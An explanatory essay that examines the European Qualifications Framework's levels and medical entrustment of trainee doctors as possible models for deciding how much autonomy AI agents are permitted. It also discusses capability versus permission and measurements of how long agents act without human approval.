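# The European Qualifications Framework as a template for AI agents' autonomy levels

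## What is the European Qualifications Framework, and what is autonomy in an AI agent?

The European Qualifications Framework (EQF) is an eight-level scale for comparing qualifications from different European countries. The examples in the European Commission's *The European Qualifications Framework for Lifelong Learning (EQF)* (2008) range from a school-leaving certificate at level 1 to a doctorate at level 8. For each level, a short level descriptor states what the holder of a qualification should know, what they should be able to do, and how much responsibility and autonomy they should be able to handle. People who deploy AI agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as answering questions, have to decide which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. The EQF is interesting to them because autonomy increases together with knowledge and skill across its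 levels.

### Why Europe built a common scale

A diploma can be hard to interpret outside the country that issued it. The European Commission's *Towards a European Qualifications Framework for Lifelong Learning* (2005), which opened a public consultation on the framework, attributes this to unclear qualifications, reluctance to recognise foreign ones, and a lack of arrangements for transferring qualifications from one setting to another. It also criticises a tendency to value learning on the job less than learning on a course.

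They proposed what they called a meta-framework, a neutral scale to which each country would relate its own, rather than a European diploma or a common curriculum. Part of the appeal is that a shared scale requires fewer comparisons. Experts from 32 countries later helped to revise the plan. Comparing that many national systems directly would involve 496 pairs, but connecting each to the same scale requires only 32 links. Joining would be voluntary and would create no legal obligations.

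Work on the framework began in 2004, and EU heads of government formally asked for it in March 2005. A consultation ran from July to December 2005. According to the European Commission, respondents broadly liked the plan but wanted it clearer and simpler. The Commission adopted a revised proposal in September 2006, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the result as a Recommendation on 23 April 2008. They asked countries to relate their qualifications systems to the EQF by 2010 and to put an EQF level on new certificates by 2012. The official summary, the European Parliament's *European Qualifications Framework (EQF) for lifelong learning*, describes these requests as non-binding recommendations.

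The text now in force is the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on the European Qualifications Framework for lifelong learning* (2017), which repealed the 2008 recommendation. It kept the eight levels and the purpose, and added an annex of criteria for connecting a national system to the EQF. The descriptors still have three parts, but the third, called "wider competences" in the 2005 draft and "competence" in 2008, is now "responsibility and autonomy". According to *The European Qualifications Framework*, a page on the EU's Europass portal, eleven countries outside the EU now take part alongside the member states.

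The original problem remains. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reports that 67% of respondents to a consultation held between December 2025 and February 2026 called current recognition procedures a major barrier because they are too long and expensive. People choose whether to answer such consultations, so this figure reflects the views of interested parties more than those of Europeans in general. The European Commission's *Fair Labour Mobility Package* followed in September 2026, and its aims include making qualifications easier to use across borders. The Commission has also proposed a regulation on the portability of qualifications and skills, which Sweden's government put out for comment in October (Regeringskansliet, *Remiss av Kommissionens förslag till förordning om portabilitet av kvalifikationer och kompetenser*, 2026). Unlike a recommendation, an EU regulation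 binds member states directly.

### How a degree comes to have an EQF level

The EQF classifies a qualification, such as a bachelor's degree in civil engineering, by its learning outcomes, not by length of study. Learning outcomes are statements of what a learner knows, understands and is able to do at the end of a learning process. The European Commission explained in 2008 that Europe's education systems are too diverse to compare in any other way.

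The university, acting as a competent authority (a body entitled to assess people and to award or recognise a qualification), then assesses the student. If it finds that the student has achieved the learning outcomes to the required standard, it awards the degree. That formal result is the qualification, so someone who has learned the whole syllabus at home does not yet have it. The Council of the European Union allows such people to seek a qualification without taking the course, but they must still be assessed. An authority can identify the relevant experience by talking to the candidate, document it, assess it formally and certify the result, which may lead to a full or partial qualification.

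National authorities then place the degree in the national qualifications framework, the country's own set of levels. Suppose the framework has ten levels and the degree is at the eighth. The country also has to relate all its levels to the EQF, which officials call referencing. It publishes a report that addresses ten criteria. For instance, there must be a demonstrable link between the national levels and the EQF descriptors, and at least two international experts from two different countries must comment in writing. An advisory group of governments, social partners (employers' bodies and trade unions) and other interested parties endorses the report if it satisfies the criteria.

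If the report matches national level 8 to EQF level 6, the engineering degree is at EQF level 6. This is the expected level for a bachelor's degree, since the Recommendation pairs the first cycle of higher education with level 6, the second (master's degrees) with level 7 and the third (doctorates) with level 8. The graduate's diploma should then show the EQF level.

National authorities assign the level to a type of qualification, so a graduate who barely passed holds the same level 6 as the one who came top of the class. Nobody at European level has examined the student or the degree. The level is therefore only as reliable as the university's assessment and the national authorities' judgement, which is why the Recommendation also lists principles for assuring the quality of both.

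### What counts as an AI agent

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers emphasize different properties. OpenAI's definition focuses on doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's focuses on a language model directing its own process and tool use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look for what such definitions share. Under a definition close to theirs, an AI agent is a software system built on one or more AI models that takes actions in an environment, such as a web browser or a company database, to carry out a task. A chatbot that logs in and cancels a subscription is an agent in this sense, but one that only explains how to cancel it is not.

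The oil company ExxonMobil runs an agent of this kind on a data platform that collects live sensor readings from drilling. Stretches of data sometimes go missing. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employee can ask the system in ordinary language to find and fix the gaps. A supervising agent passes the request to three specialised agents in turn. The first locates the gap, the second reads the logs to work out the cause, and the third starts a backfill, a job that restores the missing data. Each specialised agent reasons for only three or four steps at a time, because the designers do not trust language models with longer chains of reasoning.

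### Three meanings of autonomy

"Autonomous" can mean able to act alone, permitted to act alone, or actually acting alone, and whether the ExxonMobil system is autonomous depends on which meaning is used.

Zheng and colleagues place the system's ability at the fourth of five capability levels because it can break a goal into steps and coordinate several tools to reach it. The EQF also uses "autonomy" to mean an ability. The Council of the European Union adopted a definition of responsibility and autonomy as the learner's ability to apply knowledge and skills independently and responsibly. The learner has this ability regardless of what an employer later decides.

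ExxonMobil scores permission on a separate five-level scale. The system is at the third level, where a person watches the outcomes, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. At the fourth level, it would run its repairs with nobody supervising the steps. The company has declined to allow this because an unsupervised backfill can corrupt data that other systems depend on. Zheng and colleagues think a tighter setting would also work, in which the software only recommends repairs and people carry them out. The company can move between these settings without reassessing what the software can do.

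Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. This is close to permission, except that both the agent's developer and the organisation that deploys it decide how much to give. They stress that this decision is only loosely tied to ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a less capable one can have a great deal if its task is narrow and simple.

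What agents do alone in practice has to be measured. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across the release of new models, whereas a rise driven by ability alone should have come in jumps. Over the same period, newer users gave the agent permission to run without approval of individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

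Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It relies partly on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This support is weaker than it looks because the five hours measure how long a human would need, not how long the agent runs, as Anthropic notes, and a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised on important work. The smooth growth in run length between model releases is better evidence because it suggests that users were getting longer runs out of unchanged models, although the product around the models was also improving. There is probably a gap between ability and use, but its size is unknown.

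Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that an agent can reach higher levels of autonomy only through less outside direction or oversight. This is true if autonomy means permission or what an agent in fact does alone, but not if it means ability, which can grow while a supervisor watches as closely as before.

### The proposal

The proposal puts an agent's competence and permitted autonomy on a single scale. An agent would start at the lowest level, doing little without a person's approval, and would be allowed more autonomy as it demonstrated more competence, just as higher EQF levels combine more knowledge and skill with more autonomy.

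Demonstrated competence here means what an agent has been shown to do reliably on a defined kind of task, under stated conditions. A capability rating alone does not establish this. The ExxonMobil system's fourth-level rating reflects the kinds of things it can do, such as planning in several steps, rather than how often its repairs are correct. A statement of its demonstrated competence would need to include that success rate, and would apply only to repairing gaps in drilling data with a given set of tools and not, say, to payroll data. The EQF similarly defines competence as a "proven ability" to use knowledge and skills.

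Permitted autonomy is how far people decide to let an agent act without human involvement, and they can decide differently for different kinds of task.

Any such decision also has to consider how much harm an error could do and how hard it would be to undo. A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. Zheng and colleagues judge it capable of carrying out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only give advice, because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. A faulty backfill is easier to reverse if somebody notices it.

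No one appears to have published an attempt to apply the EQF to AI agents. Designers of autonomy scales have used other models, such as the levels of driving automation that engineers use for cars, or the user's role, which Feng and colleagues grade from operator down to observer. The capability scale at ExxonMobil is perhaps the closest to the EQF, with levels that its designers compare to a junior operator, a senior operator and a plant manager. But they deliberately rate capability and permission on separate scales, so that a high score on one does not determine the other. For now, the EQF is only an analogy for how to govern agents, and combining capability and permission in a single scale is the part of it that most needs testing.

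## What do the eight levels say about responsibility and autonomy?

The EQF describes each level in one row of a table, with entries for knowledge, skills, and responsibility and autonomy. Such a row can be called a "joint descriptor" because it ties all three entries to a single level. Anyone adapting the EQF for AI agents would rely mostly on the responsibility and autonomy entry. It covers several things, and the mixture changes from one level to the next.

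### From direct supervision to substantial authority

Europass' *Description of the eight EQF levels* gives the official wording. At level 1, the holder of a qualification can work or study under direct supervision in a structured context. At level 2, the holder is still supervised but works or studies "with some autonomy". At level 3, the holder takes responsibility for completing tasks and adapts to circumstances when solving problems.

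Supervising others first appears at level 4. The holder manages their own work within guidelines, in settings that are usually predictable but may change. They also supervise other people's routine work and take some responsibility for evaluating and improving work activities. At level 5, the holder manages and supervises in settings that change unpredictably, and reviews and develops their own performance and that of others.

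At level 6, where most bachelor's degrees belong, the holder manages complex technical or professional projects and takes responsibility for decisions in unpredictable contexts. At level 7, the holder transforms unpredictable contexts that need new strategic approaches, and contributes to professional knowledge or reviews teams' strategic performance. At level 8, the holder shows "substantial authority", innovation, autonomy, integrity and a lasting commitment to new ideas at the forefront of a field.

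The third column is easier to judge beside the other two. Four of the rows, in paraphrase, are:

| Level | Knowledge | Skills | Responsibility and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic general knowledge | Basic skills for simple tasks | Works under direct supervision in a structured setting |
| 3 | Facts, principles, processes and general concepts in a field | Completes tasks and solves problems by choosing and applying basic methods and tools | Takes responsibility for completing tasks; adapts to circumstances |
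| 4 | Factual and theoretical knowledge across a broad part of a field | Finds solutions to specific problems in the field | Manages own work within guidelines in a mostly predictable setting; supervises others' routine work |
| 6 | Advanced knowledge, with a critical grasp of theories and principles | Shows mastery and innovation on complex, unpredictable problems | Manages complex projects; takes responsibility for decisions in unpredictable settings and for developing other people professionally |

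Each row groups abilities that often occur together in people with a certain amount of education and experience, but they don't always. A technician can be very good at solving specific problems and very bad at supervising an apprentice, yet the level 4 row includes both abilities.

### Four scales in one column

The third column starts by describing how much oversight a person needs and later describes how much they can provide. At levels 1 and 2 the learner is supervised, level 3 doesn't mention supervision, and at levels 4 and 5 the learner supervises others. *Explaining the European Qualifications Framework for Lifelong Learning* (2008), a European Commission guidance note for the officials who had to apply the framework, states that supervising others is not relevant below level 4.

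The setting also becomes less predictable as the levels rise. It is structured at level 1, usually predictable at level 4 and unpredictable from level 5. Responsibility for results grows too, starting with completing a task at level 3 and extending to decisions at level 6 and the state of professional knowledge at level 7. The word "autonomy" appears only at levels 2 and 8.

A job can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. An engineer who repairs weather stations alone on remote islands makes decisions in unpredictable conditions with nobody to consult, which sounds like level 6, but may never have managed anyone. A shift leader in a packing plant supervises a dozen people in a setting that rarely changes. It is hard to say which of the two has more "responsibility and autonomy", and the column has no rule for weighing one kind against another.

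It is also unclear whether each higher level brings more independence. Level 4 holders manage themselves "within the guidelines" of their work, while the level 3 entry does not mention guidelines. On a literal reading, someone who moves from level 3 to level 4 gains people to supervise and a more varied setting, but might have no more freedom in their own work.

Readers have to infer even that supervision ends after level 2. The drafters chose to use only positive statements, so they never wrote that a person can work without supervision. They probably meant that the need for it declines, since the European Commission lists the degree of necessary support or instruction among the things that change between levels 1 and 8. But there is no statement of how much support someone at level 3 or 5 still needs.

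The drafters mixed scales for a reasonable purpose: they wanted neighbouring levels to be easy to tell apart, so they chose key words that act as thresholds. Asking whether a person needs direct supervision helps to place a school leaver but does little to place the head of a laboratory. For sorting diplomas, it therefore makes sense to use whichever trait best separates one level from the next. Mixing scales is a problem only if the column is treated as measuring a single quantity.

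### How to read a row

Officials assign a qualification to a level by reading the whole row. The EQF gives each qualification one level, so they may not put it at level 5 for knowledge and level 3 for skills. Each level also includes the levels below it, so a level 6 qualification should cover what the level 4 row describes. The drafters left this content out of the higher rows to avoid repetition.

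This inclusion rule works well for abilities, since somebody who can manage a complex project can presumably complete a task. It works less well for the first two entries in the third column, which describe conditions of work more than abilities. A person with a doctorate, for example, does not still need direct supervision. These two entries make sense only as a minimum, meaning that the holder can work at least under these conditions.

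No column counts for more than another, even though knowledge comes first. The European Commission wanted academic and vocational qualifications to be equally respected, and giving knowledge more weight would have favoured the academic ones. The note compares general school certificates, such as the French *baccalauréat général* or the GCSE taken by pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, with the exam at the end of an apprenticeship in Germany or Austria. The school certificates might demand more theoretical and factual knowledge and less practical skill than the apprenticeship exam, but they can be equally difficult to achieve.

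The EQF deals with such uneven profiles through best fit. Because a perfect match is rare, officials look for the qualification's "centre of gravity" and choose the level it matches best overall. Suppose a certificate matches level 5 on knowledge, level 4 on skills and level 3 on responsibility and autonomy. Level 4 seems the natural choice, though officials could defend level 5 if they judged knowledge to be the certificate's most important requirement, since the note contains no formula.

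An employer who sees "EQF level 4" on a certificate cannot tell from the number whether the holder is strong on theory but inexperienced at working alone, or the other way round. The missing detail is tolerable when comparing diplomas, but it would matter more if the number decided what an AI agent could do unsupervised.

The levels are ordered, but people don't have to earn qualifications in that order. In the note's example, someone with a level 3 apprenticeship certificate works for some years, enters university based on that experience, and receives a level 5 qualification. This person never held a level 4 qualification but had the level 4 abilities on arrival, because the university required them. An engineer with a doctorate who takes up economics may also earn a new qualification at a lower level without becoming a worse engineer.

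A higher level does not necessarily mean more specialisation, since some kinds of work become more general as people advance. Not every field has all eight levels. According to the note, a level 1 qualification in pharmacy is very unlikely, and so is a high-level one in housekeeping and cleaning.

### Why "competence" became "responsibility and autonomy"

In 2008 the heading of the third column was "competence". Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes how this came about in its *Analysis and overview of NQF level descriptors in European countries* (2018). The experts and officials who designed the EQF agreed early on the knowledge and skills columns but found the third much harder. Several countries regarded competence as a person's overall capacity to use what they had learned without being directed, and objected to making it one category among three. Others already used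 it as a separate category, for things like communication, teamwork and problem solving.

The compromise kept "competence" as the heading, limited the entries beneath it to autonomy and responsibility, and defined competence broadly in an annex. The same legal text therefore used the word for both a broad concept and one part of it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Recommendation on the European Qualifications Framework* (2016) acknowledged the inconsistency, and the Council removed it in 2017 by changing the heading.

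Potolea and Toma (2019), in *European Qualification Framework (EQF)*, compared the framework's two versions and found that the third column's heading had changed from "competence" to "responsibility and autonomy", but its entries were identical at all eight levels. They criticise the new heading and call its official definition, applying what one has learned "autonomously and with responsibility", a tautology. They also doubt that a qualifications framework can do without competence as a learning outcome, when training programmes everywhere set out to develop it.

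The definition is circular, but perhaps this does little harm, because officials place qualifications by the eight entries and not by the definition. Whether the second complaint holds depends on what the column should cover. If competence is the combined use of everything a person has learned, it could not fit in one column of three, and the 2017 heading at least matches the text beneath it. The new heading did not settle how responsibility relates to autonomy, or why supervising others belongs with either.

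### How countries changed the column

Countries do not have to copy the EQF's columns, and many have not. Cedefop compared the descriptors of all 39 countries then taking part. Only Ireland, France and the United Kingdom had national frameworks before the EQF, so the other 36 could consult the European table when writing theirs. Many of them broadened the knowledge and skills columns, for instance by adding communication or learning skills, but most of the differences are in the third column, responsibility and autonomy.

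Estonia and Portugal use the EQF descriptors directly, though Portugal calls the third column "attitudes" and adds a fourth for context, which covers how predictable and complex the situation is. This gives one of the four scales in the third column a column of its own. Lithuania did something similar by basing its descriptors on an activity's characteristics, autonomy and variability.

Other countries put more into the responsibility and autonomy column. Norway has "general competence" and Poland "social competence", which covers identity, cooperation and responsibility. Ireland divides competence into context, role, learning to learn, and insight. These additions suit national priorities, but Cedefop notes that they blur the boundary with the skills column. The descriptors do not make it obvious how a problem-solving skill differs from a problem-solving competence.

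Scotland's framework has five categories. One of them is "Autonomy, Accountability and Working with Others", which explicitly combines more than one thing. Cedefop calls Scotland an exception in encouraging employers to use its levels directly. Scotland offers them tools for recruiting and selecting staff, planning training and gaining recognition for in-house courses.

Germany starts from the idea of action competence, the readiness and ability to use everything one has learned in a considered and responsible way. It divides this into professional competence, which consists of knowledge and skills, and personal competence, which consists of social competence and autonomy. Leadership and teamwork fall under social competence, so the autonomy category no longer has to include managing other people. Cedefop's comparison puts Germany in the same group as the German-speaking, Flemish and French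 communities of Belgium. Frameworks in this group treat competence as the overarching idea, on the view that nobody can sensibly judge knowledge, skills and attitudes separately.

There is wide agreement that a level should include some indication of independence and responsibility, but much less on what counts as either. Two countries can both match a qualification to EQF level 4 even if the third columns of their national frameworks contain different criteria. Best fit allows this because they match the level as a whole.

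### A proposal to separate independence from difficulty

Potolea and Toma analysed the column in more detail than any of these countries. They sorted the wording of the EQF table into context, the nature and complexity of the task, autonomy, and responsibility. Only task and autonomy had wording at every level, and responsibility had none at levels 1 and 2. They consider this a mistake, since even people doing simple tasks are responsible for their own safety and the quality of their work. They suggest adding "strict limited professional responsibility" at level 1 and "limited professional responsibility" at level 2. Portugal already specifies responsibility for one's own tasks, and none for other people's, at level 2.

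In the paper's sorting of the EQF descriptors, managing complex activities or projects appears under both autonomy and responsibility at level 6, and the task heading had to be filled from the skills column. This is some evidence for the paper's criticism that the EQF does not clearly separate these concepts.

Their remedy is two grids, one for autonomy and one for responsibility. The rows of both grids are the same four types of task: routine tasks that a fixed procedure will solve, typical problems that a person can recognise from earlier ones, critical problems that need some exploration, and highly complex or open problems whose solution advances the field. The columns of the autonomy grid are four degrees of supervision: constant supervision and assistance, supervision at certain critical stages, partial supervision, and none. The responsibility grid has four columns, from minimum to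 maximum responsibility.

The autonomy grid has the advantage of rating task difficulty and supervision separately. Someone who has done the same routine stock check alone for ten years has an easy task and no supervision. A trainee helping with a difficult research problem while an experienced colleague watches every step is at the opposite corner of the grid. The EQF has no row for either person, because difficulty and independence rise together in its table.

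Potolea and Toma would keep the levels, and they still expect supervision to fall and accountability to rise from level 1 to level 8. They treat autonomy as the primary idea because people can justifiably be held responsible only for decisions they were free to make. They suggest using the grids to plan how a learner moves from close control to independence, and to assess the learner's progress. The proposal is still conceptual, based on a reading of the 2008 and 2017 texts and on the two authors' experience with Romanian qualifications. They report no trial showing that assessors who use the grids reach the same answers.

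### How well the descriptors have worked

In a 2017 study reported by Cedefop, Keevy and colleagues tested, for a group of southern African countries, whether each EQF level describes more than the level below. They compared each column of descriptors with an established model of learning. The knowledge column rose clearly overall, but levels 1 to 3 were hard to distinguish, as were levels 4 and 5. The skills column rose smoothly to level 5, but they could not distinguish the four highest levels, although Cedefop suspects that the model they used was too abstract for the purpose.

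The third column did best when compared with a model by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in which people progress from novices who need supervision to experts who go beyond existing interpretations. The column rose smoothly from level 1 to level 8. This result offers limited reassurance because the model was an important source for the EQF, and a text tends to agree with its source. The model also has no stage defined by managing other people, so the smooth rise cannot show that the column measures one thing. As Cedefop points out, the result also depends on how the person making the comparison reads both texts.

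Evidence from working life is less favourable. A pilot project led by the German vehicle inspection association DEKRA concluded in 2012 that the descriptors do not distinguish well between levels of competence. It found that the terms for complexity, change and predictability were used inconsistently, and called for a fuller account of what people do and in what context. Cedefop is positive overall. It accepts that the descriptors need regular review, but considers the areas of common understanding larger than the differences. By the end of 2017, 34 countries had formally linked their frameworks to the EQF.

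Cedefop's comparison is hardly independent, since Jens Bjørnåvold, one of the experts who wrote it, also helped write the Commission's 2008 guidance note. The comparison is also explicitly limited to terms and concepts. It shows that countries have adopted similar words, which Cedefop itself calls a first step that cannot produce mutual trust on its own.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Council Recommendation of 22 May 2017* (2024) looked at how the EQF is used as well as how it is worded. It covered 38 countries from June 2017 to June 2022. Its evidence came from documents, interviews, national case studies, a targeted survey of about 120 people and a public consultation with 229 responses. The Commission had no figures for how transparent or comparable qualifications were in 2017, so it used the state of implementation that year as its baseline.

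The number of national frameworks with EQF levels on their certificates and diplomas rose from 19 to 35. All participants except Spain, Bosnia and Herzegovina and the German-speaking Community of Belgium had finished linking their qualifications to the EQF. In the survey, 83% of respondents agreed that the EQF had made qualifications more transparent, comparable and portable, as did 85% of those in the consultation. A smaller share, 60%, agreed that the present use of learning outcomes makes qualifications easier to understand and compare across countries.

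Few of the people the EQF is meant to help seem to know much about it. Only 33% of qualification holders on the Europass platform said they knew their EQF level, and the figure for employers who assess CVs was 53%. The share is probably lower in the general population, because people who use an EU careers website are more likely than most to have come across an EU framework. In the consultation, 51 of 60 people who work with qualifications professionally had heard of the EQF, compared with 21 of 42 who only hold one. A staff member of ETF, the EU agency that supports training reform in neighbouring countries, also concedes in a blog post that most citizens and employers have yet to encounter it.

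The evaluation could not establish any direct effect on employment or mobility. Around half of those consulted thought the EQF contributed to each, but many found the question hard to answer and pointed to other causes, such as the economy. The European Commission also concluded that the benefits clearly outweigh the costs, but it relied on people's perceptions because it could not quantify the benefits. These findings are decent evidence that specialists find a common scale useful, but they don't show whether two qualifications at the same level call for the same degree of independence, which someone borrowing the third column would most want to know.

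Academic critics have questioned both the text of the descriptors and the expectations attached to it. Jörg Markowitsch and Karin Luomi-Messerer examined the descriptors' origin and meaning in a 2007 article, published in German in Cedefop's *Europäische Zeitschrift für Berufsbildung*. Later researchers cite them for the view that the EQF is a lowest common denominator, the most that member states could agree on, and describes occupations in less breadth and depth than a dedicated system such as the American database O*NET. Both also helped write the 2008 guidance note, which gives the standard defence that the descriptors are deliberately general because they have to cover everything from basic schooling to doctorates, and that countries are free to add detail.

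Many countries have done so. Germany, for instance, has two wordings of the level 6 knowledge entry, one for academic subjects and one for occupations. The defence is good for a scale that connects national frameworks, but much less helpful to anyone who wants to place a single qualification or worker from the European text alone.

Brockmann, Clarke and Winch describe the EQF as a "competence framework". The Commission's note rejects that label on the grounds that the EQF classifies qualifications and was never intended for individual competences, and that a learning outcome can consist of knowledge alone. The confusion is understandable, because the descriptors list what people can do and one of their columns was then called "competence".

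There is also broader doubt about whether such frameworks achieve much. *What is the evidence for the impact of NQFs* (2012), a review of national qualifications frameworks around the world, found that their effects varied greatly between countries, were smaller than expected, often took many years to appear, and were sometimes negative. Defenders can point to Ireland, where 74% of respondents to a 2017 impact study agreed that the national framework's learning outcomes approach had improved course design, and around 70% that it had improved assessment. These figures again reflect opinions, and they concern a national framework that is older and more detailed than the EQF.

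In *Ten years after* (2019), Sandra Bohlinger criticises policymakers for treating qualifications frameworks as a panacea. She sees the frameworks as a typical education reform that spreads around the world and makes institutions resemble each other, whether or not it solves the problems it was designed for. Their spread is not in dispute. According to ETF, 25 of its 29 partner countries are developing a framework, and it counts the EQF's role as a global model among its big successes. But some resemblance is the point of a common scale, so the spread alone doesn't show whether Bohlinger is right. She would be wrong if the levels helped people abroad make better decisions about qualifications, and there is not yet much evidence that they do.

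## Does an EQF level allow anyone to work unsupervised?

An EQF level does not permit anyone to work unsupervised. Phrases in the third column, such as "under direct supervision", can suggest otherwise because they sound like terms of employment. They describe what a graduate should be able to handle, and someone else decides what the graduate is allowed to do.

### Where permission comes from

The Council of the European Union states in the preamble to the 2017 Recommendation that the EQF "does not describe specific qualifications or an individual's competences". It is also careful to say that qualifications signal to employers what their holders "in principle" know and can do.

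In its 2008 guidance note, the European Commission ruled out using EQF levels to classify occupations or individual competences, because the levels do not reflect what particular tasks or jobs require. Accountancy shows how much a level and a job's requirements can differ. According to the note, many countries expect public accountants to have a university degree and five to ten years of experience, and to pass further examinations, before they receive a certificate.

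For most jobs, the employer decides who may work unsupervised. The EQF doesn't prevent a logistics company from letting someone with a level 2 certificate run a warehouse alone at night, or from requiring someone with a master's degree to have every letter countersigned. In regulated professions such as medicine, the law also restricts who may do the work, usually through a licence. The Council of the European Union notes that a qualification may be a condition of entry to such a profession. But once a country has recognised someone's professional qualifications under the EU's 2005 directive on the subject, the EQF level on the certificate is not supposed to affect their access to the labour market. The levels have an indirect role because the directive provides for common training frameworks, which are shared sets of knowledge, skills and competences for a profession. These frameworks have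 to use EQF levels.

The European Commission also warned designers of other frameworks not to use the descriptors as a blueprint without considering their own needs. Designers could take the descriptors as a starting point and change or add to them. The Commission was referring to national and sectoral qualifications frameworks, and a scale for AI agents is further from the EQF's purpose than any of these. Such a scale most needs a rule for deciding which agents may act alone, and the descriptors do not contain one.

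### How trainee doctors earn permission

Medical training does have a rule for allowing unsupervised work. Junior doctors have to treat real patients in order to learn, so someone must keep deciding what they may do and how closely to watch them. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education at University Medical Center Utrecht, proposed making this decision separately for each "entrustable professional activity", or EPA. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) defines an EPA as a unit of professional practice that a supervisor can fully entrust to a trainee who has demonstrated the competence to do it unsupervised. Managing patients with cataract is one example, and taking a patient's temperature and recording it without anyone double-checking is a much smaller one.

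The approach fills a gap between two older ones, medical licences, which cover far more than any one teacher can check, and general competencies such as communication or professionalism, which are hard to assess apart from actual work. In *When I say … entrustability*, ten Cate (2019) responded to drifting usage by pointing out that "entrustable" describes the activity and not the trainee, so no doctor is entrustable in general.

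A full description of an entrustable professional activity (EPA) has eight parts, including the activity's scope, its risks, the evidence assessors need, and how long permission lasts if the trainee does not practise. Ten Cate and Taylor added the part about risks because assessors tend to think about how a decision affects the trainee and overlook future patients. They write that struggling trainees are promoted by default when there is too little evidence to justify holding them back.

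### One procedure at five levels

The scale has five levels of supervision. One of the activities that ten Cate gives as examples in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) is lumbar puncture in a child, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back to collect spinal fluid. It takes technical skill, collaboration with colleagues, and communication. A trainee could progress through the levels like this:

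- **Level 1:** The trainee watches and does not touch the needle.
- **Level 2:** The trainee does the puncture with the supervisor in the room, ready to step in.
- **Level 3:** The supervisor leaves the room but can come quickly if the trainee calls.
- **Level 4:** The trainee works unsupervised. For someone still in training, this means distant supervision only.
- **Level 5:** The trainee supervises more junior colleagues who are learning the procedure.

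The first four levels measure how much supervision the trainee gets. The fifth, like the EQF from level 4 upwards, switches to supervising others, and a doctor with excellent technique may be a poor teacher. This problem is smaller than in the EQF because the doctor supervises only the activity they have already mastered.

Each trainee has a separate level for each activity. Ten Cate and Taylor give the example of an imaginary trainee, Jones. Early in the third year of specialist training, Jones may already supervise others in one activity but still needs a supervisor in the room for another. A single overall level for Jones would be wrong for at least one of these activities.

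Supervisors make ad hoc decisions every day, such as sending a trainee to assess a new patient and agreeing to review the case in the morning. These decisions depend on the patient, the setting and how ready the trainee seems. A formal decision, called summative in the literature, also covers future patients, and in many programmes a committee makes it. Suppose the committee has moved the trainee to level 4 for lumbar punctures. If a dangerously ill child arrives that night, the supervisor can still choose to stand by the bed without changing the trainee's level.

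Formal decisions need more evidence. For most small activities, Utrecht's medical school requires two observations and two discussions, all recent and satisfactory, before a student moves to indirect supervision. In the discussions, the supervisor checks whether the student knows what to do, has the background knowledge, understands the risks, and has a plan for unusual patients or complications. Ten Cate and Taylor think it can be revealing simply to ask students what they will do when they don't know what to do.

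They treat such numbers as guidelines and want experts to make the final judgement, because they have seen committees make worse decisions by calculating competence from a count of assessments. Experience alone can also be a poor guide to competence. They cite a study by Spier and colleagues of doctors learning colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The usual rule was 140 supervised procedures before working unsupervised, but it took 500 before every trainee in the study reached a 90% success rate.

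According to ten Cate, a formal entrustment decision recognises a trainee's ability, right and duty to act. A trainee entrusted with lumbar punctures, for example, has shown that they can do one, may now do it unsupervised, and is expected to do it when a patient needs one. An EQF level describes only ability. Even in medicine the right is incomplete, since ten Cate and Taylor concede that a formal entrustment decision may have no legal status. For the system to work fully, regulators, insurers and patients would have to accept that someone still in training can bear full responsibility for a specific task.

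### What supervisors weigh besides skill

Supervisors consider more qualities when deciding whether to let a trainee work unsupervised than when filling in an assessment form. In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, Ten Cate and Chen (2020) analysed ten studies, most of them based on interviews, of what clinicians look for in a trainee. Skill at the task came first, and the other qualities formed four groups, which were integrity, reliability, humility and agency. Trainees with integrity report truthfully, admit mistakes and put the patient first. Reliable trainees do what they said they would, consistently and carefully. Humble trainees know their limits and ask for help. Trainees with agency act before being prompted, for instance by volunteering bad news, a quality that earlier frameworks had not named separately.

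One clinician said they trusted a trainee because "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks me for help". This matters because a supervisor who has left the room can help the patient only if the trainee recognises the problem and calls.

Ten Cate and Chen chose the studies they thought had contributed most, including some that ten Cate had taken part in, so the list is an informed synthesis rather than a neutral survey. It also leaves out influences unrelated to the trainee. Supervisors differ in how readily they trust people, and their decisions vary with the time of day, the complexity of the case and who else is available. When supervisors have not seen enough of a trainee's work, they rely on the trainee's reputation or year of training.

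*Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of trust. Presumptive trust relies on credentials alone, initial trust on first impressions, and grounded trust on accumulated evidence that the person deserves it. An EQF level can justify only presumptive trust. Entrustment is meant to replace it with grounded trust for one activity at a time.

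### How consistent are entrustment decisions?

Researchers usually test consistency by collecting many ratings and estimating how much of the variation between them comes from each source. If the ratings mostly reflect ability, rather than who was watching or what happened that day, differences between trainees should account for a large share of the variation. Published estimates of that share range from 5% to almost 80%.

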